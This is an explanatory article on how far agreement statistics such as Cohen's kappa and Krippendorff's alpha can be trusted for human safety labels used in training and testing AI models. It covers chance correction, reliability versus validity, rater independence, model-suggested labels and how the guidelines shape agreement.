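# How much to trust agreement statistics on human safety labels

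## What does an agreement statistic measure?

Human safety labels are people's judgements about an AI system's inputs and outputs, such as whether a prompt is dangerous, whether a response is unsafe, or which of two responses is safer. Developers use these labels to train and test models. Since people often disagree about what is harmful, researchers commonly have several people label the same material and publish an agreement statistic, a number that summarises how often the labels matched. The practice comes from content analysis, the branch of social science that turns texts into countable data, and computational linguists adopted it in the mid-1990s.

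### Safety labels in training and testing

Much of the training material is preference data, meaning human choices between two or more responses to the same prompt. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines two widely used preference datasets, one from the AI company Anthropic and one from Peking University. Both record which of two responses people preferred overall, and the Peking University dataset also records which they found more helpful and which safer. A developer typically trains a separate model to predict such choices, then adjusts the main model to produce responses that the separate model scores highly. Whatever influenced people's choices can therefore also influence the main model's behaviour.

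Harm labels are judgements of whether a prompt or response is unsafe, or of how unsafe it is and in what way. They are often used as the standard in tests. *CourtGuard* (2026) presents a framework for checking model output against written safety policies. Three people labelled responses under a policy from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and the paper uses their labels as the gold standard for its own evaluation suite.

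Both uses appear in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 clinicians helped the company with conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence, including by writing ideal responses and rating the safety of responses from different models. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39–52% fewer undesired ones from a new GPT-5 model than from the older GPT-4o. The experts agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, so two experts differed about one time in four on the judgements used to measure the improvement.

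*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) gives the usual reason for publishing an agreement statistic, which is that people who agree consistently probably understand their instructions the same way and will keep applying them that way. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) found a social reason too when they interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. Most of those who managed such projects calculated agreement and tried to get it high because they felt outsiders would not accept the labels otherwise. Several granted that high agreement does not necessarily mean the labels are correct.

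### Terms

A rater is a person who assigns labels. Papers also call raters annotators, coders, labellers or observers. An item is what a rater labels, such as a prompt, a response or a pair of responses. The guidelines are the written instructions raters apply, which content analysts call a codebook. The construct is the concept the labels are meant to measure, such as harmfulness or helpfulness.

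Nobody can observe harmfulness directly, so a labelling project has to get from the construct to the labels in steps. Drawing on measurement theory, Harvey and colleagues describe four: the team defines the construct explicitly, builds an instrument for measuring it (here, mainly the guidelines), applies the instrument to the items, and examines the results for reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which other raters following the same instructions would produce the same labels. Validity is the degree to which the labels measure the construct.

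### From percent agreement to a chance-corrected coefficient

The simplest agreement statistic is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters gave the same label. With more than two raters, researchers usually take the share of rater pairs that match on each item and average it over the items. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, work through a small case. Two raters sort 100 utterances from dialogues into statements and requests for information, with these results:

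| | Rater A: statement | Rater A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Rater B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The raters agree on 20 statements and 50 requests and split on the other 30 items, so percent agreement is 70%. Some of that would have arisen even if neither rater had read the utterances. Two people who assign two labels by tossing coins will match half the time, and with three equally likely labels they will match a third of the time. A chance-corrected coefficient removes this part:

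coefficient = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The numerator is the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Expected agreement depends on how often each rater used each label. Rater A called 30% of the items statements and rater B called 40% statements, so if they chose independently, both would say "statement" on 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of items and "request" on 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. Expected agreement is the sum, 54%. The coefficient is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.16 / 0.46, or about 0.35.

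This version is Cohen's kappa. Related coefficients use the same formula but estimate chance agreement differently, and two of them give 0.34 and 0.40 on the same table. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) defines the zero point of a good reliability measure as no statistical relationship between the labels and the items. A kappa of 0.35 means that the raters' agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect, not that 35% of the labels are right.

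The correction matters most when one label is much more common than the other, as is often the case with harm. Artstein and Poesio borrow an example in which 95% of items belong to one category. Two raters who assigned labels at random in that proportion would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of items. An observed agreement of 90% is therefore slightly worse than chance, and the coefficient is just below zero.

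The same effect appears in published data. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports four text-labelling studies in which fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. Raw agreement exceeded 85% in all four, but Krippendorff's alpha stayed below 0.45. Alpha is a chance-corrected coefficient that counts disagreements and accepts any number of raters. Each study had only 100 texts, so changing a single label could change alpha substantially. In the *CourtGuard* data, all raters agreed on 92% of the responses to one set of attack prompts and 93% of the responses to another. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.53 for the first set and 0.89 for the second. If three raters labelled every response, the rarer label would have made up about 6% of the labels in the first set and about a third in the second.

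The percentages from OpenAI's clinicians are hard to interpret for the same reason. If two raters agree on 74% of responses, the middle of the range, and each calls half the responses undesirable, the agreement expected by chance is 50% and Cohen's kappa is 0.48. If each calls only a fifth of them undesirable, the agreement expected by chance rises to 68% and kappa drops to 0.19.

### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

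There are three kinds of reliability, which differ in what is compared. Klaus Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, ranks them by the strength of the evidence they provide.

Stability, the weakest form of reliability, is the consistency of one rater over time. It is tested by giving the same person the same items again after an interval. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported such a test. If two raters each repeat their own labels faithfully but still differ from each other, carelessness is a poor explanation for the difference, which a comparison between raters alone could not show.

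Reproducibility, which Krippendorff also calls replicability, is the degree to which different raters, working separately from the same instructions, arrive at the same labels. Agreement between raters is a test of this kind of reliability, provided that they really did work separately. Agreement may be low because individual raters are inconsistent with themselves, because they interpret the items or the guidelines differently from each other, or both.

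Accuracy is the strongest, and means matching a trusted standard. Such standards are rare because, as Krippendorff points out, anyone who already had correct labels for every item would not need raters. Teams sometimes compare raters with "gold labels" on part of the data, but those labels usually come from experts. The comparison then measures accuracy only to the extent that the experts are right, and in practice it may be another test of whether two groups of people agree.

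### Why agreement cannot establish validity

Guidelines can easily produce labels that are reliable but invalid. Suppose the guidelines tell raters to mark every response containing the word "bomb" as unsafe. Raters would agree almost perfectly, and a second team would reproduce their labels. But both teams would mark a history of the Second World War as unsafe and a recipe for nerve gas as safe.

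The standard view in content analysis is that agreement is still necessary for validity. Artstein and Poesio reason that if raters are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the data. In their table of 100 utterances, two raters disagree on 30. If every utterance has one correct label, one rater must be wrong on each of those 30, so at least 30 of the 200 labels are wrong and the raters' average accuracy cannot exceed 85%. Agreement on the other 70 does not guarantee accuracy, because both raters could be wrong on all of them, which would leave average accuracy at 15%. Artstein and Poesio compare such raters to two witnesses of the same event who share a prejudice and are both mistaken.

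In labelling work, the shared prejudice can be mundane. Harvey and colleagues mention raters who misunderstand the concept in the same way, make the same flawed assumption, or interpret an ambiguous instruction alike.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows with real data that highly reliable ratings can still have low validity. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated 1,600 machine-written news summaries from 1 to 5 under the same instructions. For coherence, the reliability of the experts' average score was 0.79 and that of the crowdworkers' average was 0.83, on a scale where 1 means no noise. Given those reliabilities, the two averages should correlate at about 0.81 if they measure the same thing, but they correlated at 0.04. Results were similar for the three other qualities that the panels rated. The experts' scores depended partly on which system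 had written the summary, whereas the crowdworkers' scores varied with the source article and hardly at all with the system. Narayanan does not claim that either panel was right, but the two cannot both have been measuring coherence in the same sense, and neither panel's reliability figure would have revealed this.

Evidence for validity has to come from something other than agreement. Following Jacobs and Wallach, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists several forms of evidence: whether the measurement covers all relevant aspects of the construct, correlates with other measurements of it, and predicts what the construct ought to predict. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) points out that the distinction between reliability and validity matters in practice. An unreliable measurement may rest on a sound idea and need only a better implementation, but if the measurement is invalid, training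 the raters better will just make them produce the wrong labels more consistently.

Some content analysts also reject the necessity claim. In *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023) dispute the assumption that every item has one correct label. A text may contain too little information to classify, it may have several meanings, or two categories in the guidelines may fit it equally well. For example, a worried parent or someone planning suicide could write a prompt asking what dose of a common painkiller is fatal. If raters disagreed about how to label it, their disagreement would reflect the prompt's ambiguity. Guidelines requiring raters to assume the worst would raise the agreement coefficient but remove that information. Baden and colleagues describe this as trading validity for reliability.

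They count disagreement as valid only if it is replicable, meaning that a new group of raters would split over the same items. Careless errors would fall on different items each time. This account seems to fit prompts like the one about painkillers better than the standard view does. The standard view still applies where the guidelines determine an answer and some raters miss it.

A low coefficient alone does not show why raters disagreed. Harvey and colleagues distinguish four causes: the rater ignored the instructions, the instructions were vague, the item lacked necessary information, or the answer depends on the rater's values. For example, information was missing in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images. Average Cohen's kappa between pairs of raters fell to 0.63 on malicious image edits. The paper attributes this to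 the difficulty of inferring harmful intent from the edited picture alone, and retraining the raters would not supply the missing information.

### A shared concept or a procedure

High figures pose a similar difficulty, and it is the main one for anyone reading a dataset paper. If the two raters of the 100 utterances talked through their 30 disagreements and settled 24 of them, each giving way equally often, percent agreement would rise from 70% to 94% and Cohen's kappa from 0.35 to about 0.87. Two strangers labelling the utterances independently could produce the same table, and their kappa of 0.87 would be good evidence that another pair using the same guidelines would agree with each other. When the figure comes from raters who talked, it shows that those two people reached a settlement, and the best available estimate of another pair's agreement is still 0.35.

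Narayanan reports that when three experts rated the news summaries, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, when each could see the others' scores. Krippendorff warns that discussion, consensus, thorough but undocumented training and choosing close acquaintances as raters all produce deceptively high agreement. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) adds that even raters who have no contact with each other may agree only because they share rules of thumb. The raters for *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* all had backgrounds in AI safety, and their average Cohen's kappa was 0.85 on one of the benchmark's two kinds of safety judgement. That could mean that the harms in question are obvious to anyone, or that people from one profession have learned to judge harm by the same standard.

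To tell these apart, a reader needs to know how the raters worked, and papers often leave that out. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract what 1,603 computational linguistics papers reported about 2,667 labelling tasks. The papers gave the number of labelled items for 86% of the tasks, but they released the guidelines for 34% and described the raters' training for 19%.

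## What must be true of the labelling before the number means anything?

Readers use an agreement figure to predict what another group of raters would do with the same instructions. Content analysts accept that prediction only if the labelling met certain conditions. In his 2004 textbook, which Artstein and Poesio summarise, Krippendorff asks for at least three raters, chosen by criteria that other researchers could reuse. The raters should work separately, follow fixed written instructions, and label a representative sample of items. Hayes and Krippendorff add that the items should not depend on one another. A team that departs from these conditions can still calculate a coefficient, but it describes only what those raters did on that occasion.

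### Fixed guidelines and replaceable raters

A second team receives only the written guidelines, so these have to contain whatever produced the first team's agreement. According to Artstein and Poesio, computational linguists often break this condition by adding rules during labelling.

Suppose two raters label 1,000 prompts and agree on 70% of the first 300. Most of their disagreements concern violent fiction, so the project lead rules that fiction is safe, and they agree on 90% of the remaining 700. Pooled agreement is 84%, a rate that neither version of the guidelines produced. If the lead announced the ruling in a chat channel and never wrote it into the guidelines, a second team using the published version should expect agreement closer to 70%. Having the raters relabel the first 300 prompts would not solve the problem, because the lead wrote the rule to fit those prompts, and new ones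 will raise questions the rule does not cover.

The criteria for choosing raters matter because a second team has to find comparable people. Artstein and Poesio single out experts, especially long-term collaborators, who may agree because they know what the research is for rather than because they follow the instructions. Hayes and Krippendorff want raters to be common enough for others to find elsewhere. This need not rule out specialists. Another company could recruit psychiatrists to judge conversations about suicide, but not the three colleagues who spent a year drafting a harm policy together.

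People can develop their own shared standards just by training together. In *A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability*, a master's thesis from about 1974, Wildman had 16 students record nine kinds of disruptive behaviour from videotapes of nursery-school children. The students trained in pairs, half with an instructor and half without. They agreed with their own partners 70% of the time and with students from other pairs trained the same way 62% of the time. Average agreement was 66% both with and without an instructor, but the two groups' standards differed, since the instructor's students recorded significantly more disruptive behaviour.

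In *The effects of feedback on observer reliability*, observers who worked in pairs agreed with each other more than with a prepared standard record. Independent mistakes would produce the opposite pattern. If two raters choose between two labels, each match a correct standard on 80% of items and make their mistakes independently, they will agree with each other on only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of items. Raters who agree with each other more than with the standard must be departing from it together. Using three or more raters, as Krippendorff prefers, partly protects against this because a larger group is less likely to share one odd reading of the guidelines.

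### Separate labels

Independence means that no rater's label depends on another's. Artstein and Poesio list two familiar breaches: raters discuss their judgements and settle them by majority vote, or they consult each other when they meet a problem the guidelines do not cover.

Letting raters consult on hard cases can raise agreement substantially even if they do so on few items, because those are the items on which they would have disagreed. Suppose two raters working alone would differ on 12% of items. They ask a supervisor about the hardest 8%, where they would have differed three times out of four, and both enter her answer. This removes half of their disagreements and raises agreement from 88% to 94%. Her answers may well improve the labels, but both raters' labels on those items now record her judgement, and a new team with another supervisor might not reach it.

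### Observers who knew about the check

Raters may also label differently depending on who checks their work. Psychologists documented this in the early 1970s, when many sent observers into homes and classrooms to record children's behaviour using a list of categories. They usually trained the observers until they agreed well, then let them work alone with occasional checks or none.

Reid (1970), in *Reliability assessment of observation data*, found that every observer was less accurate when they thought he could not check their accuracy than when they knew he was checking it. Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, report the drop as an average of 25 percentage points in agreement with a standard record between the end of training and the first day of hidden checks. Reid's observers had to master 33 categories and had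 a median of six hours' training, so inexperience could have caused the drop.

*Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* (Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues, 1973) made that explanation less likely. Its observers had at least three months of training and experience and used only nine categories, yet Taplin and Reid report that agreement fell even further. Two assessors measured the observers' agreement at the same time, each using a different version of the category definitions, and the observers knew about only one of them. They agreed more with that assessor. Carelessness cannot explain the difference, because the experimenters compared the same records with both assessors. The observers had moved their criteria towards those of the person they expected to satisfy. When they did not know about any check, their agreement with both assessors was much lower.

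A safety rater who knows which senior reviewer will grade their work could adapt in the same way. Their agreement with the project's "gold labels" would then rise as they learned that reviewer's habits.

*The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data*, a working paper by Reid and DeMaster, reports the most dramatic figures, from two pilot studies. In the first, two assistants recorded the behaviour of preschool children until they had agreed at least 80% of the time for three days running. The experimenters then told them they would be watching different children, which would mean nobody could compare their records, but for part of each session they watched the same child. Agreement fell from 82% on the last day of training to 27% the next day, and stayed between 23% and 42% over the following nine days. In the second study, two other pairs expected the experimenters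 to announce any checks. Their agreement reached 76% and 72% on the announced days and ranged from 57% to 66% on the others. These four observers happened to attend a psychology lecture that described Reid's earlier deception. Their agreement was close to the training standard that day but fell again the next.

Six observers are too few to establish the size of an effect. Taplin and Reid ran a larger experiment with 18 students, who coded videotapes of mothers and children until they matched a standard record at least 70% of the time on two consecutive days. One group was then told that nobody would check their work, the second that the experimenter would check a random fifth of it, and the third that the experimenter would check it on announced days. Agreement fell in all three groups, even the one expecting random checks, by an average of 16%. The third group's agreement was higher on the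 announced days than in the sessions just before and after.

Luck probably explains part of these drops. Training ended once an observer had two or three good days in a row, and such a run is partly luck, so later scores would have slipped anyway. But luck does not explain why scores recovered on announced days.

The effect also varies widely. In Wildman's thesis, agreement was 68% when the students knew of the check and 64% when they did not. *Coding of interactions* reports no decline among eight observers who had completed 150 hours of training and then met the project director every week, partly to discuss unusual cases. Those meetings kept the observers consistent with each other, but they also made the director's spoken rulings part of the instructions, and a second team would not have heard those rulings.

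These effects may differ in size for text raters, who can reread an item, unlike someone watching children in real time. But the same arrangement is common in text labelling. Artstein and Poesio say that researchers in computational linguistics most commonly use agreement measures to infer the reliability of a large dataset, in which one person labelled each item, from a small subset that several people labelled. If raters recognise the subset as a test, they may take more care over it than over the rest. Taplin and Reid thought hidden checks were impossible in many observational settings, but they are simple on a labelling platform, where the team can send one item to two raters without telling either of them.

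### Labels suggested by a model

Some labelling tools now show raters a language model's proposed label, which they can accept or change. Everyone who labels the item sees the same proposal, so their labels are no longer independent even if they never communicate.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop? (2025)* reports a preregistered experiment in which 350 crowdworkers provided 7,000 labels on subjective tasks, some with suggestions from a model and some without. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. People adopted the suggestions so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly. Language models scored significantly higher when evaluated against the assisted labels, which is a serious problem for any safety test that treats human labels as the standard. The paper also cites earlier research in which suggestions increased agreement between raters.

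Showing raters a model's suggested labels can greatly increase their agreement without changing how they understand the guidelines. Suppose two raters, like those who labelled the 100 utterances, agree on 70% of items when they work alone, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35. A model now suggests a label for every item, and its suggestions match each rater's own judgement 70% of the time. Each rater independently accepts the suggestion without thinking on 80% of items and labels the other 20% as before. Both accept it on 64% of items, so they agree on all of those. On the remaining 36%, at least one rater judges the item alone, and they agree 70% of the time. Overall agreement is therefore 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.70 = 89%, and if the model labels 35% of the utterances as statements, Cohen's kappa is about 0.76. The result would be the same if most of the model's suggestions were wrong.

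A rater who pastes items into a chatbot creates the same dependence without the project's knowledge. If two raters consult the same chatbot, their agreement partly measures how consistently it answers the same question. A manager who watches only the agreement figure will see an apparent improvement, and one who dismisses raters for low agreement will tend to keep those who copy from a chatbot. One warning sign would be raters who make the same mistakes, when those mistakes are typical of a particular chatbot.

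AI suggestions can help raters, for example by pointing out a passage that a tired rater would have missed, but it is hard to tell how much of the agreement they created. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, propose a protocol for ambiguous video labelling that tracks the consistency between raters separately from how they edit the suggestions. High consistency with hardly any edits would point to copying, although it could also mean that the suggestions were good. To separate these explanations, a team can have raters label a random share of the items without suggestions and calculate the coefficient from that share alone.

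### The same text in front of every rater

Raters can disagree simply because they saw different things. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) asked two people to judge whether a language model's output contained an attempt to call a software tool. The first rater's display showed only the first 2,400 characters of each output, while the second rater's showed the whole text. Cohen's kappa was 0.736 across 97 outputs. On the 62 outputs that both raters saw in identical form, they agreed on 61, and kappa was 0.967.

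The display accounts for only part of that gap. Wang and Sang rechecked twelve outputs in which an automatic classifier had found a tool call and the first rater had not. Missing text caused only one of these misses. In the other eleven, the rater had mistaken a block of code for a direct answer and stopped reading before the call further down. Excluding the outputs with unequal displays also excluded long ones, which are easier to misread on any display. The raters agreed on only 24 of the 35 excluded outputs. The value of 0.967 is therefore an estimate for the shorter outputs, and measuring agreement on the longer ones would require a new test in which both raters read the full text.

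These labels concerned tool calls, but a harm rater faces the same risk when a conversation turns dangerous on its fifth page. Layout can affect labels even when the text is identical. In an experiment on labelling hate speech, Beck found that labels changed significantly depending on whether the classification tasks appeared on one screen or two.

### A sample that represents the whole

Agreement on a sample supports a conclusion about the whole dataset only if the sample resembles it. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example of the intended procedure, five observers rated how a newspaper portrayed a political candidate's chances in 40 articles, drawn at random from those published in one week. They trained first and then judged the articles separately, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76. To test how much this value depended on which judgements were in the sample, Hayes and Krippendorff redrew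 pairs of judgements from the data 10,000 times and recalculated alpha each time. The middle 95% of the results lay between 0.71 and 0.81, and about 95% were below 0.80. If the researchers had needed an alpha of at least 0.80 for the whole week's coverage, they could have concluded from this test that they probably did not have it. If they had picked the 40 articles for their clarity, they could not have used the same calculation to judge agreement on the rest.

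Representative sampling is difficult for safety datasets because harm is often rare. Suppose two raters each make independent mistakes on 10% of items, whether or not the items are harmful. They will agree on 82% of items regardless of how many are harmful. If half the items in the test sample are harmful, the agreement expected by chance is 50% and Cohen's kappa is 0.64. If only 5% of the full dataset is harmful, each rater will call 14% of its items harmful, chance agreement rises to 76%, and kappa falls to 0.25. A team that published 0.64 from the half-harmful sample would overstate kappa for the dataset it released.

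A small random sample may contain almost no harmful items. Artstein and Poesio report Krippendorff's rule that each category should occur often enough to yield at least five agreements by chance. If two raters each call half the items harmful, 20 items are enough, because 0.5 × 0.5 × 20 = 5. If they each call 5% harmful, the sample needs 2,000 items. Few teams will pay for that many duplicate labels. They can instead add extra harmful items, disclose this, and weight the results so that each kind of item counts in proportion to its share of the dataset.

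The sample should also cover every domain in which raters will apply the guidelines, because each has its own complications. Agreement on insults in social media posts is weak evidence about agreement on chemistry questions. And the items must be independent of one another. Raters make roughly one decision across a hundred rewordings of a single attack prompt, so a coefficient based on those rewordings looks far more precise than it is.

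### What published studies disclose

Readers can check these conditions only if authors describe them. *Content Analysis in Mass Communication* (Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken, 2002) examined 200 content analyses from 1994 to 1998. Only 137 (69%) reported anything about reliability. The table shows how many of those 137 left out facts a reader would need.

| Missing information | Share of the 137 studies |
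|---|---|
| Amount of training | 86% |
| Whether or how the team resolved disagreements | 74% |
| Reliability of individual variables | 59% |
| Size of the reliability sample | 38% |
| Number of raters in the reliability test | 9% |

Averaging agreement over several variables can hide one on which the raters barely agreed. Fifteen of the studies reported that raters had discussed specific items while labelling the reliability sample, which means their labels were not independent. The true number may be higher, since other studies may not have reported such discussions. Lombard and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 163 content analyses of news. About 55% of those analyses did not make clear who had done the labelling, and a similar share did not state whether raters had worked independently or by consensus.

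Lombard and colleagues advise researchers not to act as raters if they can avoid it, yet two of the three did the labelling themselves, after several rounds of testing, discussing and revising the instrument. They disclosed this, so readers can allow for it.

Krippendorff replied to their paper in *Reliability in Content Analysis (2004)*, which discussed how the coefficients they had compared behave. Practice seems to have improved slowly since then. *Mistakes and How to Avoid Mistakes in Using Intercoder Reliability Indices (2015)* found persistent misuse of reliability statistics over 30 years in two major communication journals.

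### Independence under a long safety policy

It may be impossible to meet these conditions with a real safety policy, which may run to dozens of pages, with exceptions for fiction, medicine and journalism. Raters learn the policy by talking through examples, and the company has to revise it when users find new ways to misuse a model. Forbidding all consultation would probably make the labels worse. Artstein and Poesio themselves doubt that all of Krippendorff's recommendations suit computational linguistics.

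Raters may train together as long as they label the test items independently. Lombard and colleagues set out a procedure for this. Raters first practise on items that ideally lie outside the dataset, while the team revises the guidelines as problems appear. They then label a pilot sample of around 30 items without consulting each other. If agreement is too low, they return to training. Once it is adequate, they label a fresh representative sample, again independently, and the team publishes the agreement from that final test. Lombard and colleagues suggest that this sample contain at least 50 items or 10% of the dataset, and rarely more than 300. When harm is rare, a sample of that size is too small to satisfy Krippendorff's rule.

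The final test has to be separate from the pilots because a team that keeps retraining raters until a pilot succeeds will sometimes stop at one that succeeded by chance. Lombard and colleagues let teams add the pilot items to the final sample if agreement on them was adequate. This weakens the protection slightly and pushes the published figure up, because pilots with poor agreement are left out.

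Training raters together still limits what their agreement can show. If one trainer taught all the raters, their agreement predicts how well her next group will agree, but raters at a second company with only the policy document may agree less. Publishing the training examples along with the guidelines reduces this difference. A stricter test would have two trainers prepare separate groups from the same documents and then compare labels across the groups.

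Raters can still consult each other in everyday work, provided the software saves each rater's first answer before any discussion and the team calculates agreement from those answers. When the policy changes, the old figure no longer applies, and the team needs to run another test on new items. A label for cases that the policy does not settle would also let raters flag a hard case during the test without asking a colleague. If they use it on the same items, the policy has a gap that the team can fix, but if they use it on different items, they disagree about what the policy covers.

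## How much of the agreement do the guidelines and the choice of raters create?

Raters who work separately on a representative sample can still agree for reasons that have little to do with a shared idea of harm. They may have followed guidelines that specify how to label difficult cases, or the team may have hired only people who already shared its judgments.

### Descriptive and prescriptive labelling

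In descriptive labelling, raters give their own opinion of an item, while in prescriptive labelling they judge whether it meets a written rule, regardless of that opinion. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the distinction and argued that a project should choose according to what it needs the labels for. A researcher comparing people's views on hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a social media company training a filter to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

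When raters are applying a rule, a low agreement coefficient points to a problem the team should fix, because either someone has misapplied the rule or the rule is inadequate. When raters are giving their own opinions, a low coefficient may simply reflect that their opinions differ. Many datasets fit neither description. Röttger and colleagues mention one whose guidelines listed 11 criteria for hate speech, including the use of a "problematic" hashtag, and raters had to decide for themselves which hashtags were problematic.

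*BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, is a recent prescriptive example. Its raters saw an item, its risk category and the relevant safety rule, and decided whether the item violated that rule. Their individual judgements matched the benchmark's model-generated labels 81.6% of the time overall, and 72.6% of the time on responses that the team had deliberately placed near the policy boundary.

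### The same posts under three sets of instructions

Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter by randomly assigning 60 crowdworkers to three groups of 20 and having everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but had only a one-sentence definition, which required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group or its members.

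| Instructions | Average percent agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

A change in prevalence cannot explain the jump in kappa. The published figures imply that the rarer label made up about 20% of the labels in the two groups with low agreement and about 17% in the group with guidelines, so chance agreement was similar in all three.

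The agreement of 0.78 shows that ordinary crowdworkers could apply this rule consistently, even to difficult posts, but not that they agreed with its definition of hatefulness. People from the same pool reached only 0.20 when asked for their own views. Because the assignment was random, the group with guidelines would probably have disagreed about as much if asked for its own views.

The experiment exaggerates how much people disagree about ordinary posts. Röttger and colleagues used only posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one, and they put ten men and ten women in each group to encourage disagreement. On a random sample, the opinion group would probably have agreed more, so guidelines could have increased agreement less. The prompt for the group with guidelines also told raters to disregard their feelings, while the control group's prompt did not, so the guidelines may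 not explain all of the difference between those two groups.

Other research supports the finding that a short definition does little to raise agreement. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which a definition of hate speech failed to improve agreement. In the paper's own experiment, 354 Americans rated news articles for four kinds of bias, each using a short or long version of a definition. Krippendorff's alpha among people with the same definition was 0.35 for the short versions and 0.40 for the long ones, which explained the same idea more fully and gave more examples. Guidelines seem to raise agreement substantially only when they also decide cases that the basic idea leaves open.

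### How a rule raises agreement

Guidelines create agreement most directly by ruling on hard cases. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes how the technology company Cisco writes very long definitions of harm, including one for harassment that is more than 300 lines long. When the company's existing documents contradicted each other, for example on whether criticising a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment, the team debated the question and wrote down a ruling. Raters who follow the ruling will give such criticism the same label even if they personally disagree about it.

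Such rulings can involve value judgments as well as clarification. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ban on "offensive language" that does not specify whether teachers may quote it. To clarify the rule, someone has to decide whether the educational value outweighs the offence. The raters' later agreement then reflects that person's decision.

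Even very detailed rules do not guarantee agreement. Berlin and Swanda had people apply the full definitions to 392 conversations from HarmBench, a safety test set. For non-violent crime, a category that covers everything from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing, three raters disagreed about whether the user intended harm in 30.1% of conversations. The rates were 4.3% for harassment and 2.3% for hate speech, but HarmBench has no hate speech category, so raters may have agreed on hate speech mainly because the label rarely applied. Some raters flagged death threats that had no identifiable target without working through the definition's criteria. Berlin and Swanda argue that the definitions are too long for anyone to keep in mind, so people fall back on intuition. If so, even high agreement under a long policy may come partly from intuitions that the raters already shared.

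A rule can also replace a broad concept with cues that are easy to see. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) sketches a definition of hate against sexual minorities that requires an insult or incitement, together with a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur. Raters can check for a slur more consistently than they can judge hatefulness, but they may have to not label a hateful post as hate if it relies on hints. Bhandari expects strict guidelines to enforce high agreement on cases that people would otherwise debate.

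The definition given to raters also changes what the labels measure. Wessel and colleagues gave different people different definitions of "linguistic bias" and had them rate the same 300 articles from 1 to 6. The average rating was 3.77 when the definition concerned biased word choice, 3.40 when it concerned grammar that shifts who appears responsible for an action, and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. Two teams that define "linguistic bias" differently could therefore each get their raters to agree while measuring different things.

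Finally, a team can raise agreement by merging categories that raters confuse. Suppose two raters sort 100 posts into safe, harassment and hate speech. They agree on 60 safe posts, 10 cases of harassment and 10 of hate speech. On 16 posts one says harassment and the other hate speech, and on the last 4 one says safe and the other harassment. Percent agreement is 80%, and if the disagreements run equally in both directions, Cohen's kappa is 0.63. If the team then combines harassment and hate speech into "harmful", the same judgements give 96% agreement and a kappa of 0.92.

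Merging categories is sensible if nobody needs the distinction or if it was never clear, but a kappa of 0.92 for the merged label "harmful" is no evidence that raters can tell harassment from hate speech. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) separates disagreement caused by vague boundaries, which tighter guidance can often fix, from disagreement caused by overlapping categories, which the team may have to redesign.

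Teams often choose among changes to their guidelines by watching the agreement coefficient. In *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (2025), the team revised its guidelines in rounds and considered them precise once agreement was substantial. Under that stopping rule, replacing the concept with a simpler one counts as an improvement just as much as explaining it better. The team also brought in raters who had not helped develop the guidelines. That is a good test of whether newcomers can apply them from the text alone, but newcomers would agree just as readily on a simpler concept.

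### Questions, layouts and examples

The way a labelling task is presented can change the labels even when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task, all with the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language. Raters labelled 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when both options appeared on one screen, and 33.5% when they went through all their tweets for hate speech and then again for offensive language.

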